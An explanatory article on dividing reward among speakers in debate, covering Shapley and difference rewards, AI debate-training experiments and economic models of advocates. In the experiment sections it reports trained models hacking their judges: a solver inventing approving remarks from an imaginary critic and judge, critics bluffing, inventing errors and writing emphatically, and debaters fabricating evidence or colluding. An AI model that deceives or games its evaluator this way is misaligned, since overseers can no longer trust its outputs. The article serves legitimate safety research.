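# Rewarding decisive versus cumulative contributions in multi-party argument and debate training

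## How an argument can be given credit

In a multi-party argument, several people or AI systems try to persuade a judge, who then gives a final decision, the *verdict*. If a reward depends on the verdict, a *credit rule* divides it among the speakers, using the verdict and the record of the discussion. The division is seldom obvious. A remark may change the judge's mind only because of an earlier one, and excellent evidence may arrive after she has made up her mind.

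### Debate as a way of training models

Developers train AI models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the kinds that earn high reward more frequent. In debate training, a model earns reward by convincing a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this method for questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. Two AI agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human then picks the agent who gave the most useful true information, and whatever one agent wins the other loses. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter account for general readers, compares this to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. The jurors know less than the witnesses but may still be able to tell whose argument is better.

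In a debate about where to go on vacation, one agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali leads because it sounds warmer, until the first agent points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second agent replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Debate training depends on an empirical assumption, which Irving and colleagues state as the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

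"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture, while the two debaters saw all of it. Each debater named a digit, one right and one wrong, and they took turns revealing pixels to support their answers. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels from the debaters, even though the debater arguing for the wrong digit chose half of them. The test favors the honest debater, since a debater can choose a misleading pixel but cannot fake one.

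This game divides reward crudely, because the winner takes everything and an agent's best and worst statements earn the same. Debate training still works much like this. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) reward one model with the fraction r of the judge's votes and its critic with 1 − r. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won by writing at length because the judge favoured long answers. Irving and colleagues kept the game strictly adversarial because two agents rewarded for acting honestly could agree on a consistent set of lies, and nobody would have a motive to expose them.

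Irving and colleagues also considered dividing the debate more finely, with a different pair of agents at each step and the judge deciding who won each pair. An agent at step seven would then have no incentive to defend a lie from step two. But the judge would have to grade single statements from the middle of an argument. The researchers note that an amateur can see who won a game of Go without knowing which moves were mistakes.

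When there are more than two speakers, or when a designer wants to reward statements separately, the designer has to decide how much credit each contribution deserves. A single shared reward avoids this problem, but *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), on teams of language models that plan and search together, describes how such a reward hides good individual work behind the team's overall result. A shared reward also teaches a model that contributed nonsense to a winning side to contribute more of it.

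### Three arguments about a parcel

Suppose a judge must decide whether a parcel reached a customer. She starts from the verdict that it did not. Three people each hold one piece of evidence for the opposite view:

- A is a photograph of the customer holding the parcel.
- B is the courier's log, which records a delivery to 12 Mill Lane.
- C is a lease, which shows that the customer lives at 12 Mill Lane.

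The photograph is enough to change her verdict. The log and the lease are also enough, but only together, because a delivery to some address doesn't help until she knows whose address it is. Suppose also that the parcel did arrive, so the new verdict is right, and that a right verdict is worth 1 to the group. The three people speak in the order B, C, A.

The *verdict-flip reward* gives all credit to the contribution after which the judge's decision changed. Here that is C, the lease, so its holder gets 1 and the others get nothing. But a lease alone is not evidence of a delivery. If the lease had come first and the log second, the log would have earned 1 and the lease nothing. The photograph, the strongest evidence of the three, earns nothing because it came last.

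The *belief-shift reward* credits each contribution for how far it moved the judge's probability, usually using a score that depends on the final answer. Suppose the judge's probability of delivery starts at 20% and rises to 30% after the log, 70% after the lease and 90% after the photograph. A common choice is the quadratic score, which gives a forecast p the value 1 − (1 − p)² if the event happened and 1 − p² if it did not. Each speaker receives the change in score after their contribution. If the parcel was delivered, this is 0.15 for the log, 0.40 for the lease and 0.08 for the photograph. If it never arrived, all three rewards are negative, and the photograph's is −0.32. A speaker who only repeats a point receives nothing, provided that the judge notices the repetition.

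A *surviving-claim reward* gives credit to each claim that is unrefuted at the end, whether or not the verdict needed it, so it requires no measure of influence. Nobody has refuted the log, the lease or the photograph, so each earns 1. If a rival showed that the log was for a different parcel, and nobody answered, the log would earn 0. Competitive debating between people works somewhat like this, since debaters lose marks for leaving an opponent's argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues deliberately left that convention out of their game. They wanted a debater to be able to win by finding a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, so that a short debate could settle a large question.

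### What would have happened without this speaker

The *difference reward* compares the group's actual score with the score it would have had without one contributor:

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

Here z stands for everything the contributors did, z₋ᵢ for the same with contributor i removed, and G for the group's score. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* presents an early version of the difference reward, called the "Wonderful Life" reward. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) lists two advantages. Anything a contributor does to raise their own difference reward also raises the group's score, because the subtracted term leaves out their actions. The subtraction also removes much of the noise from other participants, so a learner can see the effect of its own actions.

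In the parcel case, the difference reward gives each contributor zero, because removing any one contribution leaves the verdict unchanged. The log and lease persuade the judge without the photograph, and the photograph persuades the judge if either document is missing. Yet the three contributors together turned a wrong verdict into a right one. If the holder of the photograph had not taken part, the contributors of the log and the lease would each have received 1, since removing either document would have made the verdict wrong. The rewards therefore need not add up to the value of the verdict.

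The formula also requires a designer to choose what replaces the missing contribution. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), which credits the idea behind the formula to Wolpert and Tumer, calls this replacement a "default action" and notes that it can be hard to choose. It adds that every agent needs its own simulation. For an argument, the natural default is silence, which a designer can implement in two ways. She can remove one speaker's lines from the transcript and show the rest to the judge again, which takes little compute. Or she can rerun the whole discussion without that speaker, in which case somebody else might produce the photograph.

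Whether the score without an agent comes from a rerun or an edited transcript affects what a model learns. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, a 2026 paper on agents that work together, proves that subtracting this score leaves the average direction of learning unchanged if the score is independent of what the agent did in the current discussion. A rerun meets this condition, but an edited transcript generally does not, because the remaining replies were responses to the missing agent.

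### Averaging over orders

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, asks for a contributor's marginal effect in every order in which the group could have assembled, and takes the average. With n contributors and a score G(S) for each possible subset S of them, contributor i receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[G(S \cup \{i\}) - G(S)\bigr]$$

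N is the full set of contributors and |S| the number of them in S. The bracket is what i adds when exactly the members of S have already spoken. The fraction in front of it is the share of all orders in which that happens. Three arguments have six orders:

| Order | Argument that changes the verdict |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | A |
| A, C, B | A |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

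The photograph changes the verdict in four of the six orders, so it receives 2/3. The log and the lease each change it in one order and receive 1/6 each. The formula gives the same result, because the photograph adds 1 when nothing has been presented (weight 1/3), when only the log has been presented (1/6) and when only the lease has been presented (1/6), and it adds nothing when both have been presented.

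When a verdict is yes or no, as in the table, a contributor's Shapley value is the probability that they flip the verdict when the order is random. It equals the verdict-flip reward averaged over all possible orders. Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, used the value this way to measure the power of voters in legislatures, including the United States Congress. If a designer shuffled the arguments before the judge saw them and rewarded whichever contributor flipped the verdict, each would earn their Shapley value on average, and the judge would need to hear the case only once.

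This shortcut works only if the judge's verdict depends on which arguments she has heard, not their order, and every argument pushes the verdict the same way. With rebuttals, an argument can flip the verdict back, so its Shapley value becomes the chance that it flips the verdict towards the better answer minus the chance that it flips the verdict away. The idea fits real discussions even less well because some orders make no sense, such as a rebuttal that comes before the claim it rebuts.

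Shapley's rule has a strong formal claim to fairness because it is the only rule with all four of these properties. The shares add up to the group's score. Two interchangeable contributors, like the log and the lease, receive equal shares. A contributor who never changes the score receives nothing. If a group is scored on two tasks, each contributor's share for the combined task is the sum of their shares for the separate tasks. These properties describe a fair split of credit for past contributions. They don't address how the split will affect what a debater contributes next, so they don't establish whether the rule is right for training.

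| Credit rule, order B, C, A | A (photograph) | B (log) | C (lease) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-flip reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Belief-shift reward | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Surviving-claim reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

The last column matters to anyone with a fixed budget. The belief-shift total always equals the overall improvement in the judge's forecast, however many people speak. The surviving-claim total grows without limit as unrefuted remarks are added.

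The usual objection to the Shapley value is the work it takes to calculate. An exact calculation needs a verdict on every subset of the arguments, including the empty one, so three arguments require eight verdicts and ten require 1,024. A human judge also cannot forget the photograph in order to say what she would have thought of the log alone. Developers therefore approximate, sometimes heavily. *Who Deserves the Reward?* gives the Shapley formula but computes a difference reward for each worker model, which is the team's score minus its score with that worker masked out. In the parcel case, this method would give all three arguments zero instead of their Shapley shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. It still averaged 32.56 on four sets of research and web-search questions, against 30.81 for the best system in which all agents shared one reward. But it also rewarded agents for making valid tool calls,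 so the margin does not isolate the effect of individual credit.

### Substitutes and complements

The rules disagree so much about three pieces of evidence mostly because of how the pieces combine. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, explain this with a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are *substitutes*. Each is worth less once she knows the other, because they give her much the same information. Temperature and dew point (the temperature at which moisture in the air condenses) are *complements*. Neither is much help in predicting rain by itself, but rain is likely when the two are close together, so each is worth more once she knows the other.

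In one extreme case, two people each hold the result of a separate fair coin toss, and the question is whether the results differ. Either result alone leaves the probability at one half, but both together settle the question. If the value of information is the reduction in expected squared error, *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives the first result a value of 0 and the pair a value of 1/4. In the other extreme, both people see the same toss, and the question is how it landed. Whoever speaks first supplies the whole 1/4, and the other adds nothing.

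The log and the lease are complements, and the photograph is a substitute for both together. The log has no value alone, full value once the judge has the lease, and none once the judge has the photograph. Its value is therefore defined only relative to what else the judge knows, and each credit rule sets that differently. The verdict-flip and belief-shift rewards use whatever came earlier, the difference reward uses everything else that anyone said, and the Shapley value averages over all the possibilities.

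A designer cannot sort arguments into substitutes and complements beforehand, because the same two facts may overlap for one question and complete each other for another. Chen and Waggoner define both terms relative to a particular decision. They looked for pieces of information that would be substitutes in every decision problem and found few.

### Misleading, redundant and withheld arguments

A credit rule can fail by encouraging arguments that make the verdict worse. Every rule needs a measure of success, and during training that measure often comes from the judge. *Judge hacking* means earning reward by exploiting her errors instead of by being right. Suppose the photograph is forged and the parcel never came. If the judge's verdict sets the score, the forger still receives 2/3 under the Shapley value, which divides the score but doesn't correct it. A belief-shift reward does better,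 but only if someone eventually learns the truth.

An argument can also mislead when every statement in it is true. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modeled a simplified debate in which the two sides may reveal only true facts and the judge will hear only a limited number of them. A dishonest debater can reveal an unlikely problem with the right answer, knowing that an equally unlikely fix exists. The judge's confidence in that answer drops until the honest side uses a turn to reveal the fix. With enough such problems, the dishonest side can stall until the judge stops listening. Irving and colleagues observe that win-or-lose scoring also gives a losing debater reason to gamble, just as a losing Go player starts a large fight, and a misleading claim is one way to gamble. They suggest graded scores between −1 and 1 as a possible remedy, since a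 move that worsens the expected result would then lower the debater's score on average.

A *redundant argument* adds nothing to what others have already said. The surviving-claim reward is the most vulnerable to redundant arguments, because the holder of the photograph could crop it into three pictures and be rewarded for each. Shapley credit is also vulnerable, since adding an exact copy of A would raise the two copies' combined share to 5/6, from the 2/3 that A earns alone. Banning repetition is only a limited remedy. Software can block an identical sentence, as Kovařík and Carey point out, but only the judge can recognise an old point in new words. A ban that is too strict would also exclude useful confirmation. The photograph came last and did not flip the verdict, but it moved the judge from 70% to 90%.

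A *withheld argument* is a relevant one that its holder delays or never gives because staying silent earns a higher reward. Under the verdict-flip reward, the holders of the log and the lease each want the other to speak first, and without the photograph they might both wait forever. The holder of the photograph, by contrast, should speak at once, before the two documents make it superfluous. Kovařík and Carey give a more difficult case, in which an answer is right only if every fact on a list holds. The honest debater has to reveal the whole list, while the opponent, who knows the same facts, only has to avoid mentioning them. The opponent wins if the list is longer than the number of turns the honest debater gets. This is the hardest of the three faults to observe, because a transcript does not show what a speaker chose to leave out. To find it, a researcher needs a theoretical model of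 the speakers' incentives, or an experiment in which she knows what each speaker held at the start.

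## Debate training in which the judge's verdict is the whole reward

Researchers who train models to debate have mostly based the reward on the judge's verdict alone. The first attempts achieved little: in Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, training two debaters to argue over two possible answers did not make the judge significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first clear gain. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to argue about short stories that the judge could read only through quotations the debaters chose. The reward for each speech was the judge's expected final confidence in the speaker's side, which they estimated by playing out the rest of the debate. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a model to persuade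 the judge without an opponent brought no such gain.

One of the two debaters in that experiment always had to defend a wrong answer. In a real task nobody knows which answer is wrong, and a developer wants the model to produce good answers in the first place. Google DeepMind's August 2026 experiment was closer to a real task.

### One model as solver and critic

Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class served as both solver and critic. The solver wrote a solution with a final answer, and the critic read it and wrote a short attack on it. Both could reason privately before writing. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed while the solver improved. On its own, the judge could solve about two thirds of the problems, slightly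 more than the solver could at the start, but the solver soon overtook it.

The judge voted eight times on each transcript on whether the solver's final answer was correct. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In a longer version, the solver also wrote a rebuttal, which earned the same reward as the solution. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure accuracy and to train one comparison model. They kept the answers out of debate training because debate is meant for tasks that have no answer key.

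| Who took part | Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | Judge's votes | 72.6% |
| Solver and critic | Judge's votes | 74.7% |
| Solver alone | True answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first row and the last. The absolute gain is only two points, based on four training runs with a critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this figure is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

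The larger difference came after the peak. The solver's accuracy levelled off when it trained with a critic, but fell without one even as its reward kept rising. A developer with no answer key can't tell when to stop training at the peak, so a method that holds its peak accuracy is more useful than the two points suggest.

The judge's reliability followed the same pattern. The researchers measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

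$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(a+c)(b+d)(c+d)}}$$

Here a and b are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepted, and c and d are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that it rejected. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for a judge who guesses. It fell steadily when the solver worked alone and stayed stable for much longer when the solver faced a critic.

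When trained without a critic, the solver learned to invent favorable remarks from a critic and a judge. One problem asked in how many orders a secretary might type the letters left in an in-tray after lunch. The solver wrongly answered 128, overlooking the possibility that the secretary typed the last letter before lunch. It then added remarks from an imaginary critic who could find no flaws and an imaginary judge who found the logic clean, and the real judge accepted the answer. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such impersonations. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. A solver that faced a critic did not develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

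### What the reward taught the critic

The critic has an advantage in this game because it reads the solution before choosing an attack, while the solver has to prepare for every possible attack. Kenton and colleagues explain in a post about the work that, in early runs without a word limit, the critic's long critiques won on almost every prompt and the solver's accuracy collapsed. They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on what the judge could see, with a penalty that grew with the number of words over the limit. All three limits kept training stable and gave similar peak accuracy, but at 150 words the critic started using bold type and emphatic language and could occasionally dominate the game. The researchers now expect debate training to end in judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

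Under the word limits, a critic may drop an objection about a subtle mistake in a proof for one that is easier to state, because explaining the mistake to a weaker reader can take more than 150 words. The experiment does not show how often this happened.

Besides using length, the critic learned to point out steps that the solver really had skipped, which the judge found convincing, and to quibble about the wording of the problem, for instance whether "numbers" meant real or complex ones. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. This behavior departed from the default prompt, which called the critic an "Honest Broker" and told it to find "the single, outcome-changing error" and to confirm any solution that had none. A second prompt asked only for the best evidence against the solution. After training, the two prompts produced the same behavior.

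The way the reward is calculated explains why. If the solution is correct and the critic concedes this, all eight votes go to the solver and the critic earns nothing. If the critic instead raises a quibble, it earns 1/8 for swaying a single vote and still nothing for swaying none. Bluffing can raise the critic's reward but never lower it, so a reward-maximizing critic should never concede.

Kenton and colleagues say that debate is still working correctly when the critic lies, and they compare the critic to a defense attorney, who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. At deployment they keep only the solver's first response, so they care about the critic only for its effect on the solver. They were less happy that the critic wrote in capitals and demanded that the judge find a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. The critic's habits also matter because the solver and critic are the same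 network, so a developer who discards the critic's turns still keeps whatever the model learned by writing them. The team leaves the effect of debate training on deception to later work.

Two other runs show that the reward can outweigh instructions. In one, the prompt told the solver to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. Its accuracy still rose to about the usual peak during training, apparently because solving the problem was the easier way to win. In the other, the prompt told the critic to mislead a weakened judge, which could not reason before answering and had to reply in under 50 words. When the solution was correct, the reward and the instruction both favored a false attack on it. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge kept accepting them.

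The rebuttal also helped, but only when the judge was weakened. In that setting, the coefficient dropped least with a rebuttal, more with a critique alone, and most with neither. The rebuttal also brought the solver's accuracy almost back to its level under the normal judge. The rebuttals were full of bold type and accusations against the critic.

One remedy is to reward the critic when the judge reaches the right verdict, instead of when the critic wins. Kenton and colleagues tried this with a fixed solver, using the true answers to check the verdicts, but the critic improved only slowly. In a separate run that rewarded it for classifying solutions itself, the critic learned to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones quite well, so the slow improvement was not due to a lack of knowledge. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy or that its verdicts were too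 hard to change. The remedy also requires the true answers, which debate is supposed to do without.

### One number for a whole critique

One debate concerned three logarithms that had to form a geometric sequence. The solver correctly found both possible values, 64 and 1/4. The critic objected that the solver had applied a certain equation to every value of a variable, which was true but harmless. It also claimed that the solver had contradicted itself and had not ruled out other values, both of which were false. The judge's first vote went to the solver. If the critique had succeeded, a single reward would have covered all three points equally, whether true or false, and would not have shown which of them moved the judge.

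The training procedure does separate one turn from another. For each problem, it picks a turn at random and keeps everything before it fixed. If that turn is the critique, the model writes several critiques of the same solution, and each debate continues to a verdict. The procedure trains the model only on the chosen turn. Although a solution and a rebuttal both nominally receive r, the rebuttal gets no credit for a good solution, because all the rebuttals being compared follow the same one.

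Within a turn there is no such separation. The model can still learn something over thousands of debates, since critiques that contain a useful kind of point will receive more reward on average than critiques that don't. But this learning is slow, and it favors whatever can be used on many problems, such as the trick of writing in capital letters, over an objection that is decisive against one particular proof. In runs with a fifth of the usual data, Kenton and colleagues found that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. They attribute this to the judge's weaknesses being much the same from one problem to the next, while the mathematics is different each time.

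A word limit partly makes up for this. Under a limit, a point that does not sway the judge takes up room that a better point could have used, so padded critiques lose to unpadded ones. Without one, a redundant argument does not reduce the critic's reward, and it increases the reward if the judge likes length. The limit discourages only redundant points. It does not discourage lies, which can be as short as true statements.

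### Whether the verdict deserves trust

Rewarding debaters only for the verdict also rewards them for exploiting any weakness in the judge. Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a very similar concurrent experiment, in which another group trained a Qwen model as both solver and critic under a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy also rose in that experiment, but the judge became less reliable. The critic learned to make harsh, spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. When the critic had two turns, it sometimes agreed with the solution in the first and condemned it in the last, when the solver could no longer reply.

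A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, because its learning depends on whether a correct solution gets more reward than a wrong one to the same problem. If spurious objections lower both rewards by about the same amount, the correct solution still gets more. The solver loses this signal once the judge rejects nearly everything. Kenton and colleagues point out that the other group's model could already solve and judge most of its problems before training, which left little for debate to add, and that the group had cut the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens (roughly, short pieces of words). The two experiments also used different judges and different problems, so comparing them doesn't show what caused the different results.

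Both experiments tested the judge by comparing its verdicts with an answer key as training went on. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, made a similar comparison without training any models. They tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The critic could agree or disagree with the solution. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which averages separate scores for right and wrong answers, so a judge gains little by always giving the same verdict.

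Debate beat a solver arguing alone in three of the five pairs, by 7 to 16 points, and made no difference in the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken, summarizing the objection as if it were testimony. Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. This is the more useful correction for training, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the solver to repeat it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the two conditions seen in the successful pairs are cheap to check before anyone pays for training.

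In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked human judges what they believed before and after a debate, to distinguish what they learned in it from what they already knew. The topics were obscure scientific developments, and about half the judges started with a mistaken general belief. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but did not rise after a single expert argued for one answer. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from about 85% to 79%, a fall that could be due to chance.

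Carro and colleagues also tested panels of judges. Weighted voting among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining AI judges produced a significant gain. This result is relevant to the DeepMind experiment, where all eight votes came from one model. Averaging the votes reduces random variation in the reward, but it doesn't remove any bias the model has toward long or emphatic critiques, because all eight votes share it.

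Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how much cognitive biases sway human judges of debates. They wrote debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, using versions that were wordier, used jargon, contained logical fallacies, or made heavy use of the information that came first. They rewrote the truthful side in some debates and the other side in others, so they could separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of the truth. Across 369 participants, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the rewritten speeches (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Wordiness had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but no technique had a statistically significant effect by itself.

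Liu and colleagues kept only the rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary wordiness may matter less than their results suggest. But nobody had trained the debaters to exploit their judges, whereas a model rewarded for every extra vote has thousands of attempts to find what wins votes.

### A prompt that asks for decisive tests

If rewarding victory encourages bluffing, a designer might instead tell the debaters to cooperate. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared three sets of instructions. Competitive debaters tried to win the judge over to opposite answers, while consensus-seeking debaters tried to agree. Collaborative debaters also defended opposite answers, but each was told to find two to four checks that would settle the question, run them against both sides, and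 acknowledge the opponent's best correct point. Their prompt prioritized "decisive tests that flip the result if they fail" and stated penalties for repetition and unsupported claims.

Chen and colleagues begin with a theoretical result: if each debater cares only about winning, there is always an equilibrium in which their messages give the judge no information and the judge does best to ignore them. They take the idea from economic models of cheap talk, in which sending a message does not itself help or hurt the sender. The result describes the worst case, so competition does not guarantee an improvement, but competitive debates may still inform the judge.

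In the experiments, pairs of models debated whether a response written by GPT-4 contained a mistake. Competitive debaters often fabricated evidence and overstated their confidence, while consensus-seeking debaters tended to repeat each other. On the disputed cases, collaborative debaters made the most claims that were supported and enough to settle the verdict. Over ten repetitions with four pairings, collaborative debate scored 12 to 37 points higher than competitive debate. Its clearest gains over the better of the two models working alone were 2.6 and 2.1 points, when the two models were about equally good.

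Those points are on the F2 score, which deserves some caution. Write P for the share of the judge's alarms that are justified and R for the share of real mistakes that the judge catches. Then

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

This score weights catching mistakes more heavily than avoiding false alarms. About 62% of the responses contained a mistake, so a judge that declared every response wrong would have a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 1, and would score 89 out of 100. The best average for any kind of debate on these responses was 86.3. Part of the gap between the methods may therefore reflect how readily the judge found fault rather than how well it told good responses from bad. Macro-F1, which Elasky and colleagues used, does not have this problem.

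It is also unclear which instruction helped. When Chen and colleagues removed the quotation-checking system, confidence statements and self-criticism, the average score fell only from about 86.2 to 85.6. They did not report removing the request for decisive tests or the warning about repetition.

Most importantly, nobody trained these debaters, so the penalties existed only in the prompt. The DeepMind critic was also told to name one decisive error and leave out minor ones, but it stopped following those instructions once the reward favored doing otherwise. Chen and colleagues suggest training debaters on how much information each message adds, which would be a form of belief-shift reward.

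### Three or more debaters

When two debaters divide a fixed reward, each gains whatever the other loses. With three, a debater who damages one rival may have to share the gain with the other. Suppose A and B each have 40% of the judge's votes and C has 20%, and each defends a different answer. If A refutes B's answer and B's votes divide equally, A ends with 60% and C with 40%. C gains as many votes as A without saying anything. If A and B were the only debaters, A would get all of B's votes. So a rule that allows only one winner gives each debater less reason to expose a rival's mistake, and a good reason to wait for someone else to do it.

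Rewarding only the verdict discourages debaters even more from presenting evidence that works only in combination. In the parcel case, if the debaters holding the log and the lease compete for a single prize, each has an incentive to withhold its document, because the other could use it to complete the argument and win.

A third debater also makes alliances possible. In a two-player game with a fixed total reward, each player has a strategy that guarantees it a certain average result whatever the other does. With three players, two can gain together at the expense of the third, and an honest debater who would beat either rival alone can lose to the pair. Kenton and colleagues note that even two debaters could collude to fool the judge if they were already badly misaligned when training began. But if the total reward is fixed, they cannot both earn more by colluding, as two debaters out of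 three can.

A designer could keep one solver and add several critics, but would then have to decide how to reward them. If every critic receives 1 − r, a silent critic gets the same reward as the one that found the mistake. If only the critic with the decisive objection receives it, someone has to identify that objection, which can't be done from the verdict alone.

There is almost no evidence from training on any of this. All four of these training experiments, from Radhakrishnan's in 2023 to the two in 2026, had two debating roles, and Chen and colleagues list debates among more than two agents as future work. The closest is a side experiment by Kenton and colleagues that had no critic. The judge saw two solutions to the same problem, and the one it judged better received a reward of 1 and the other received 0. The solver learned to hack the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution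 at a time, because the judge was choosing on grounds other than correctness. The researchers had hoped that seeing a correct solution beside a wrong one would make the judge harder to fool.

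## Two economic models of advocates paid by the decision

The critics in debate training almost never conceded, because conceding earned them nothing. Lawyers and government ministers often have the same incentive, but economists have found a reason to employ them despite it. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) compared one neutral investigator with two opposed advocates when an employer can tie pay only to the final decision.

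An employer can seldom specify in advance what will count as good evidence, but anyone can see which side won. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993), an earlier account of the same ideas, gives the example of a lawyer whose fee depends on winning and on the damages awarded, not on the quality of the case.

### Why a neutral investigator stops halfway

A decision maker has to choose between policy A, policy B and the status quo. An investigator can look for evidence for A, for B, or for both. Each search takes effort K, which nobody else can observe, and succeeds with probability x. The decision maker adopts a policy if she sees evidence for it and none for the other. If she sees evidence for both or for neither, she keeps the status quo.

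An investigator who finds everything therefore produces the same decision as one who stays at home. Suppose he earns a bonus w whenever the decision is A or B, and nothing for the status quo. By searching on one side he expects xw − K. By searching on both he expects 2x(1 − x)w − 2K, since he now earns the bonus only if exactly one search succeeds. The second search pays only if

$$x(1-2x)\,w \ge K$$

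When x is above one half, the left side is negative, so no bonus is large enough. The second finding is more likely to cancel the first than to earn a bonus by itself. Tirole shows that setting different bonuses for A and B does not help.

When x is below one half, a bonus can work, but it is expensive. If x = 0.4 and K = 1, the bonus has to be 12.5. The investigator earns it 48% of the time, so his expected pay is 6 for work that costs him 2.

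Two advocates will do the same work for 2. One searches only for evidence favoring A and earns a bonus only if the decision is A, and the other does the same for B. Each wins with probability x(1 − x), so a bonus of K/[x(1 − x)], about 4.2 here, exactly covers the cost of searching on average. An advocate whose evidence the other side cancels earns nothing, even though he stopped the decision maker from adopting the wrong policy. The bonus is large enough to make up for this, so paying only the winner can still fairly reward effort that often doesn't decide the outcome.

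Tirole notes that if the decision maker could pay for evidence directly, she could offer K/x for each piece and would need only one investigator. He admits that he overstates the case for ignoring such rewards, since people also gain a reputation for making good arguments. *Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to contracts that depend on the information provided, and finds that partisans still cost less than impartial agents.

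*Brave New Data* (2026) models which evidence a buyer should pay for. The buyer offers an expert bonuses for proof of one answer or the other. Proof of the likelier answer is easier to find but may not change the buyer's decision. Proof of the less likely answer always changes the decision, but the expert is less inclined to look for it because the odds of finding it are low. Larger bonuses improve the search, but the buyer also pays more for discoveries that only confirm what they already believed. If searching is cheap enough, the buyer does best by rewarding both kinds of proof equally.

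The basic incentive problem has some experimental support, though it comes from selling products. Hoppe and Kusterer (2011), in *Conflicting tasks and moral hazard*, had people promote two products, either alone or with one person assigned to each. When promoting one product hurt sales of the other, people working alone promoted both significantly less often than pairs did. But Kusterer (2014), in *Incentive provision with multiple tasks and multiple agents*, reports that employers' average profit was slightly higher with one person, contrary to the theory. Many of the 474 participants reciprocated a generous wage offer by working on both products, which a model trained only to maximize its reward can't be relied on to do.

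The theory does not address how to divide credit within a side. Each side has one advocate and at most one piece of evidence, so the question that arose with the photograph, the log and the lease does not come up.

### What advocates hide

The calculations above assume that investigators hand over whatever they find. If a lone investigator can destroy evidence, he will hide one of two conflicting findings and collect his bonus. Tirole points out that this makes him work harder, because a second finding can no longer hurt him. With x = 0.6, no bonus is large enough to make an honest investigator search on both sides, but a bonus of about 4.2 is enough for one who can hide evidence. But he finds evidence for both policies 36% of the time, and the decision maker, who should then keep the status quo, sees the evidence for only one.

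Advocates also withhold evidence. An environment ministry trying to show that pollution is harmful may discover that curbing it is expensive, and it has no reason to report this. If the rival ministry has found nothing, the decision maker sees no evidence and keeps the status quo when she should have changed policy. Tirole expects policy to change too often with a lone investigator and too rarely with advocates, although he only sketches this part of the theory.

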